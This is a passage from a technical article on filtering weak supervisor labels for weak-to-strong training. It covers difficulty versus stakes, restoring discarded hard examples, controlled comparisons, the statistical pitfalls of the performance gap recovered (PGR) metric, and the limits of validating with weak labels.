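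$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}.$$

A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 12% chance for one of difficulty 3. The researchers sorted each benchmark into ten equal groups by difficulty, fine-tuned seven models on one group at a time and tested them on the others. Models improved most on groups close in difficulty to their training data. The gains shrank as the gap grew, and some models did worse than before training.

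Human ratings of difficulty generally correlated weakly with these scores. The strongest correlation was 0.56, for answer length on MATH, and many were close to zero or negative. Many of the "hard" questions in the 2024 study may therefore have been easy for a language model.

The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to, because they used different baselines. Hase and colleagues compared the results of training on easy examples with those of training on hard ones, while Kordi and colleagues measured gains over the model's performance before this training. If the model can learn little from any of the data, the second measure will be near zero whatever the difficulty. The training groups were also small, with about 130 questions each for GSM8K and 76 for MuSR, a set of long reasoning puzzles. Since the models had already gone through instruction training, a hundred or so extra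 questions may have added little.

The training method also seems to matter. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that training on simple graph-based problems improved performance on more complex ones with every method except plain supervised fine-tuning, and that reinforcement learning did best. But *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) found that models trained by reinforcement learning on easier problems failed to generalise to harder ones, while those trained on hard problems could still solve easy ones. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) studied on-policy distillation, in which a student learns from a teacher's feedback on the student's own answers, and found that training only on very easy or very hard mathematics problems generally did worse than training on a mixture.

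These studies show what a student can learn from easy data, but none of them filtered weak labels, so they don't measure what a student loses through filtering. Easy data is most likely to be enough when the student already has the required ability and the hard cases follow the same rule as the easy ones. The chess experiments by Uzunoğlu and colleagues may be an example, since their trust functions favoured easier puzzles and still produced strong students. Training on easy data is most likely to fall short when the hard cases are exceptions to a shortcut that works everywhere else.

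The curator can't check which of these applies to tasks that nobody can grade. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) makes this point about training AI agents on easily supervised tasks in the hope that they will do well on research that is hard to judge. Nobody can directly measure whether the training carried over without a way to evaluate that research.

### Difficulty and stakes are different things

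A hard case is one the supervisor often gets wrong, and a high-stakes case is one where a wrong answer does a lot of damage. Some cases are both, but many high-stakes cases are easy, and a wrong answer in a hard case is often harmless.

If $s_i$ is a well-calibrated reliability score and $c_i$ is the cost of an error, the expected harm from accepting a label is roughly

$$(1-s_i)\,c_i.$$

Suppose a supervisor is 98% sure of a child's dose of a common medicine, where a mistake would do 1,000 units of harm, and 60% sure of the year a film came out, where a mistake would do 1 unit. The expected harm is 20 units for the dose and 0.4 for the film. A filter with a 90% confidence threshold keeps the dose label without checking it and drops the film label, although a person's time would be far better spent checking the dose.

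Confidence scores such as self-consistency, agreement between models and trust functions estimate whether a label is right. They don't measure $c_i$, the harm a wrong answer would do, which depends on how someone will use the answer. The same question about a dose can come from a nurse or from a student doing homework. The curator has to supply $c_i$ separately, for instance by marking whole categories such as medical dosing or commands that delete files.

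A filter may leave almost no rare, dangerous cases to learn from. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* tested such an imbalance with sequences of computer commands, some of them malicious. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that learned from them without labels reached an AUC above 0.75. A classifier trained on a much simpler labelled task, judging which of two numbers is larger, reached 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B. It reached only 0.67 with the 8B model, for which 0.75 was possible with a balanced training set. Easy labelled data could therefore make up for missing dangerous examples, but only in the larger model.

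In the same experiments, the researchers mixed proposed solutions to mathematics problems with political opinions, which have no correct answer, and measured how strongly each method judged them true or false. A good method would be decisive about the mathematics and undecided about the opinions. Every method that did not use gold labels for the mixture was about as decisive on the opinions as on the mathematics. A confidence filter could therefore keep contested opinions as if they were settled facts, even though for some uses these labels most need a person's attention.

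### Restoring the lost cases

A curator can recover hard cases by setting a quota for them, paying experts for gold labels or having the student relabel them. In the opening example, the quota keeps the 600 most reliable labels on hard examples, and 55% of those labels are correct. With gold labeling, experts label 200 of the discarded hard examples. With relabeling, the student gives consistent answers to 400 of the discarded hard examples and is right on 85% of those.

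| Treatment | Hard examples | Correct labels among them | Hard share of data | Overall purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 50 | 35 (70%) | 0.9% | 97.7% |
| Quota | 600 | 330 (55%) | 10.0% | 93.7% |
| Gold labels for discarded examples | 250 | 235 (94%) | 4.4% | 97.8% |
| Relabelling by the student | 450 | 375 (83%) | 7.7% | 96.9% |

A quota fully restores the proportions and requires no extra resources, but nearly half of the labels on hard questions are wrong. If those errors are systematic, the student may learn them. Quotas by topic are safer than quotas by difficulty because a topic usually includes easy questions too. The curator can filter within each topic, keeping the most reliable half of the counting problems and the most reliable half of the algebra problems. Shi and colleagues did not try this, but it would have prevented the fall from 10.79% to 4.31% in their experiments.

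Quotas by difficulty work well when the curator can check the answers. *DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined a popular dataset built by sampling solutions to MATH problems and keeping those that reached the gold answer. The filter made no mistakes about the final answers, but 51.1% of the hardest problems got no new solution, because every problem was given the same number of attempts and the model rarely solved the hardest ones.

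The researchers kept sampling until each problem had enough correct solutions. One version collected 40 for every problem. Another collected up to 192 per problem, in proportion to how often the model failed, and at least one for the easiest problems. A model that solves a problem 80% of the time needs about 50 attempts to produce 40 correct solutions, and one that solves it 2% of the time needs about 2,000, so the researchers also capped the number of attempts. Students trained on either dataset did better on average over six benchmarks than students trained on a dataset of the same size built with equal attempts per problem. But without gold answers, extra attempts on a hard problem mostly produce more wrong solutions, and the curator can't tell which solutions to keep.

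A quota of hard examples may not need to be large. *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (2026) describes training translation models to use required technical terms. With the same amount of data, the models used the required terms 78.7% of the time after training only on easy examples and 89.9% after training only on hard ones. Training on a mixture with 25% hard examples produced 71% of that gain. Both kinds of example had passed the same quality checks, so these results apply to hard examples with good labels. Scores on a general measure of translation quality differed little, at 66.5 for the easy set and 67.0 to 67.4 for the sets that included hard examples.

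Gold labels are the most reliable way to restore lost cases and the only one of the three that can correct an error shared by supervisor and student. They are also the most expensive, so they should go first to high-stakes categories, including examples that passed the filter with high scores. The rest of the budget can go to a small random sample of the discarded examples, to check how many of their labels were correct and whether the losses are concentrated in one topic or group.

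Relabelling examples with the student's own consistent answers is cheaper than expert labelling and restores more examples, but it works only where the student is already fairly good. The gold labels from the discarded sample can also test this. Where the student's consistent answers are often wrong, the curator has to get labels from experts or accept that the student will be unreliable on those questions.

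## Testing whether curation helped

A curated training set is usually smaller and cleaner than the original, and often easier, and the student may train on it for fewer steps. If accuracy rises, any of these differences could be the reason, so a fair test needs a separate comparison for each.

### Which students to compare

In an invented example, a filter keeps 5,400 of 10,000 weak labels, and the student trained on them scores 83.7%. Training five more students from the same pretrained model would show what produced that score.

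| Training data | Accuracy | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 weak labels | 81.6% | Whether filtering was worth doing |
| 5,400 random weak labels | 80.6% | Whether it matters which labels the filter kept, and not just how many |
| 5,400 weak labels with the same mix of difficulty | 81.9% | Whether the filter does more than pick easy questions |
| The selected 5,400 inputs, with gold labels | 84.8% | How much the remaining wrong labels cost |
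| 5,400 random inputs, with gold labels | 88.4% | Compared with the row above, how much the choice of inputs costs |

Here the filter beats a random selection of the same size by 3.1 points, of which 1.3 come from choosing easier questions. Correcting every remaining label would add only 1.1 points. But when both sets have gold labels, a student trained on the selected inputs scores 3.6 points lower than one trained on random inputs. This curator should restore the kinds of input the filter removed before cleaning the labels further.

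Uzunoğlu and colleagues ran the last four comparisons on chess puzzles. They never trained on the whole pool of weak labels, so their results don't show whether filtering beats training on everything. The untrained student is also worth including as a comparison, because in the chess experiments by Burns and colleagues, students with very weak supervisors sometimes did worse than the same model without fine-tuning.

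The filtered and unfiltered students should train for the same number of steps. Three passes over 5,400 examples involve 46% fewer updates than three passes over 10,000, so a filtered student could do better just because it avoided overtraining. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also gives theoretical reasons to avoid overtraining.

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, measured this effect for a method that changes the training objective to keep the student's activations close to those of the pretrained model. In one test, the method raised the student's lead over its supervisor from 1.71 to 3.57 points, but stopping ordinary training early raised it to 2.47, about 40% of the improvement. Training for equal steps isn't a perfect control for filtering, because the student makes more passes over the smaller filtered set.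 Training on a random subset of the same size for the same number of steps matches both the steps and the passes.

Repeating training with several random seeds shows how much of a difference in accuracy could be due to chance. If accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 1.4 points. With five runs per condition, the standard error falls to 0.6 points. Each run should also draw a new random subset.

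Comparing students question by question reduces the chance error from the choice of test questions, which running more seeds doesn't remove. If two students each score about 80% on 1,319 questions, treating them as separate samples gives their difference a standard error of 1.6 points. If exactly one student is right on only 10% of the questions, the question-by-question comparison lowers the standard error to 0.9 points.

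Counting wins across datasets can also mislead. In EleutherAI's experiments, the auxiliary confidence loss won on 16 of 21 datasets, and coin flips would produce at least that many wins only about 1% of the time. Yet its average gain was not statistically significant, presumably because it did much worse on some of the other datasets.

### When the gap is too small for PGR

A small gap between supervisor and ceiling magnifies every error in PGR. In one of Guo and Yang's experiments on school mathematics, the supervisor scored 5.8% and the ceiling 7.4%. With GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, the standard error of the supervisor's accuracy is

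$$\sqrt{\frac{0.058\times0.942}{1319}}\approx 0.64 \text{ points},$$

or 40% of the gap. The gap is a difference between two such estimates, with a standard error of nearly 1 point if they are independent, so there may be no real gap at all. One test question is worth almost 5 points of PGR. Size-matched filtering raised PGR from 24% to 43% in this experiment, which amounts to about four more correct answers.

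If $w$ is the supervisor's accuracy, $c$ the ceiling's, and $\sigma_s$, $\sigma_w$ and $\sigma_c$ are the standard errors for student, supervisor and ceiling, then

$$\text{SE(PGR)}\approx\frac{\sqrt{\sigma_s^2+(1-\text{PGR})^2\sigma_w^2+\text{PGR}^2\sigma_c^2}}{c-w}.$$

For the unfiltered student above, this comes to about 53 percentage points. For a supervisor at 60%, a student at 70% and a ceiling at 80%, it is about 8. The formula ignores that all three models answer the same questions, which usually makes the real error smaller. It is also reliable only when the gap is much larger than its own standard error, so 53 is only a rough guide.

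Le and colleagues report some extreme PGR values. On a dataset of preferences about harmlessness, their supervisor scored 87.97% and the ceiling 88.05%, a gap of one pair in a test of 1,222 pairs of replies. One student scored 89.20%, 1.23 points above the supervisor, which gave a PGR of 1,537.5%. In another case, the gap was 0.26 points and the student scored 3.42 points below its supervisor, which gave a PGR of −1,315%. Le and colleagues warn about such values and report PGR mainly so that readers can compare their results with earlier work.

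A PGR slightly above 100% can be real if the gap is wide, but it can also come from an unlucky run of the gold-trained ceiling model. The ceiling model should at least get the same treatment as the student. Burns and colleagues gave both their reward-model students and the ceiling model an extra stage of training on unlabelled conversations, and PGR still rose by 10 to 20 points.

The size of a negative PGR doesn't indicate how much harm training did. Two of Guo and Yang's unfiltered students had almost the same PGR, −244% and −243%, but the first scored 18.5 points below its supervisor on ethics questions and the second scored 2.4 points below its supervisor on mathematics.

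If the supervisor outscores the ceiling, the sign of PGR reverses. On HellaSwag, Guo and Yang's Mistral-7B supervisor scored 89.4%, while the ceiling, a Llama3-8B student trained on gold labels, scored 89.1%. They rightly marked PGR as invalid there. If calculated anyway, it would be about +930% for the student trained on unfiltered labels, which scored 86.6%, and −200% for the one trained on filtered labels, which scored 90.0%.

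When PGRs are averaged across datasets, a single dataset with a small gap can distort the mean. In the harmlessness tests with Qwen models, Le and colleagues' ordinary weak training had PGRs of 161%, 1,025% and −19% on three datasets, which average 389%. Dividing the total gain by the total gap instead gives 49%. It is safer to report the accuracies themselves, and to add PGR only when the gap is several times its standard error.

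### Hidden uses of gold labels

Researchers have gold labels for the task, but a person overseeing a more capable model may not. When researchers choose a threshold, seed or stopping point by test score, they use information that the real overseer would lack.

Burns and colleagues found that stopping training at peak gold accuracy added 15 points of PGR on language tasks, while stopping by agreement with held-out weak labels added only about a third as much. They acknowledge that they checked gold scores many times while developing their methods, but they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of that process.

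Other uses of gold labels are easier to miss. In chess, Uzunoğlu and colleagues tried three ways of sampling each model's answers and reported the best. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* used gold labels to decide which end of an unsupervised probe's scale meant "true". This takes a single bit of information, but it gives a probe that ranks answers backwards, with an AUC of 0.2, a score of 0.8.

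Small development sets add to the problem. *Suggested Change Is a Separate Test for Memory-Retirement Gates* (2026), a study of when to discard stored information, used a small set to select the best of 26 combinations of method and threshold. It attributes part of the drop in performance on held-out data to that selection. The automated agents in Wen and colleagues' study, which had unlimited access to test scores, faced the same problem on a much larger scale.

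### What weak labels can tune

The same 2026 study proves a result that helps explain when weak labels are good enough for validation. For yes-or-no questions, let $e$ be the student's true error rate, $\eta$ the error rate of the labels used to check it, and $b$ the share of questions on which both are wrong. The student then disagrees with the labels on a share

$$d=e+\eta-2b$$

of the questions. The measured error $d$ is too low whenever the student shares more than half of the labels' errors.

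If the labels' errors are unrelated to the student's, $b=e\eta$ and $d=\eta+(1-2\eta)e$. As long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong, a better student has a lower $d$, so the curator can safely choose the student with the lowest $d$. If the labels' errors are systematic, that choice can be wrong. Suppose the supervisor is wrong on 20% of the questions. A student that copies it perfectly has a measured error of zero. Another student is wrong on 10% of the questions, and the supervisor is also wrong on half of those. This student's measured error is 20%, so validation on weak labels picks the copy.

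Knowing the supervisor's error rate $\eta$ isn't enough to fix this. If $\eta$ is 20% and $d$ is 15%, the student's true error could be anywhere from 5% to 35%. *Evaluation Sovereignty in Metadata-Driven Classification* (2026) makes the general point that weak labels can't determine accuracy without strong assumptions about how they relate to the true labels.

Weak labels are enough to find a learning rate at which training is stable, or to check that answers are in the right format. A curator can also set the retention rate to fit a compute budget without any gold labels. But a curator can't use weak labels to measure the purity above a threshold, tell which of two filters produces the better student, or detect when a student has started to copy systematic errors.

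EleutherAI used gold labels to train the supervisor and score the finished models, and weak labels to train the student and decide when to stop training it. It still concludes that overseers of superhuman models would need a validation set more reliable than ordinary human labels. A curator can also choose settings on a different task and keep them fixed. Le and colleagues chose the strength of their method with Llama models on one dataset and kept it for all the Qwen experiments. If a curator tunes on gold labels from the target task, a fair comparison gives the baseline the same labels and allows it to train on them.

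### Testing beyond the training source

Le and colleagues' main criticism is that most weak-to-strong studies test students on data much like their training data. They instead trained each reward model on one of six preference datasets and tested it on the others in the same category (helpfulness or harmlessness). The student with the PGR of 1,537.5% scored 0.39 points below its supervisor on another harmlessness dataset.

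Weak labels caused only a small part of the shortfall on the other datasets. Students trained on weak labels in the ordinary way scored an average of 6.37 points below models trained on gold labels from those datasets. Students trained on gold labels from the original source scored 5.22 points below the same models, so the weak labels account for the remaining 1.15 points. Without the second comparison, a curator might try to fix the labels when the main problem is the narrow choice of data.

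*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) found a similar weakness in image models. With 19 kinds of image corruption, performance gap recovered (PGR) was usually lower than without a distribution shift, and sometimes negative.

### What to report, and how large a test it takes

Researchers should break down their results by difficulty and by rare group. This table does that for the invented filter. The rare group makes up 5% of the data and overlaps with the three difficulty levels. The last four columns give students' accuracy in percent.

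| Group | Share of data | Retention rate | Purity before and after | All weak labels | Random subset | Filtered | Gold, random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 80% | 94%, 97% | 92 | 91 | 95 | 96 |
| Medium | 30% | 40% | 80%, 90% | 80 | 79 | 84 | 88 |
| Hard | 20% | 10% | 55%, 70% | 58 | 57 | 55 | 70 |
| All | 100% | 54% | 82%, 94% | 81.6 | 80.6 | 83.7 | 88.4 |
| Rare group | 5% | 12% | 60%, 75% | 62 | 61 | 54 | 75 |
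| Worst group | | | | 58 (hard) | 57 (hard) | 54 (rare) | 70 (hard) |

Filtering raises average accuracy by 2.1 points but lowers accuracy in the rare group by 8 points, making it the group with the lowest accuracy. The difficulty levels should come from a source other than the filter's own score, such as published ratings. Otherwise the table will mostly show that the filter selected examples by that score.

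Purity should also be broken down by group, because errors concentrated in one group can be easy to learn. When Burns and colleagues placed all the label errors on the longest prompts, students learned them much faster than they learned the same number of errors made by a weak model.

Worst-group accuracy is biased downwards when the groups are small. If ten groups all have a true accuracy of 80% and the test has 50 questions for each, the lowest measured accuracy will average about 71% by chance alone.

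Detecting a five-point change in the rare group takes a surprisingly large test. Suppose the old student is right and the new one wrong on 10% of the group's questions, and the reverse happens on 5%. The students differ on 15%, and accuracy falls by five points. For an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level, the group needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times0.15}{0.05^2}\approx470$$

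gold-labelled questions. A random test set would have to contain about 9,400 questions to include that many. With different questions for each student and accuracies of about 60%, the group would need about 1,500 for each of them.

A test of 1,319 questions would include about 66 from the group. A five-point fall in the group's accuracy would mean about three more wrong answers and would lower overall accuracy by a quarter of a point. If the curator can recognise members of the group without knowing their labels, it takes much less work to collect 470 of them directly and weight the group at 5% in the overall score. These numbers account only for chance in the choice of questions, so the curator still has to train each student several times to measure the variation between training runs.
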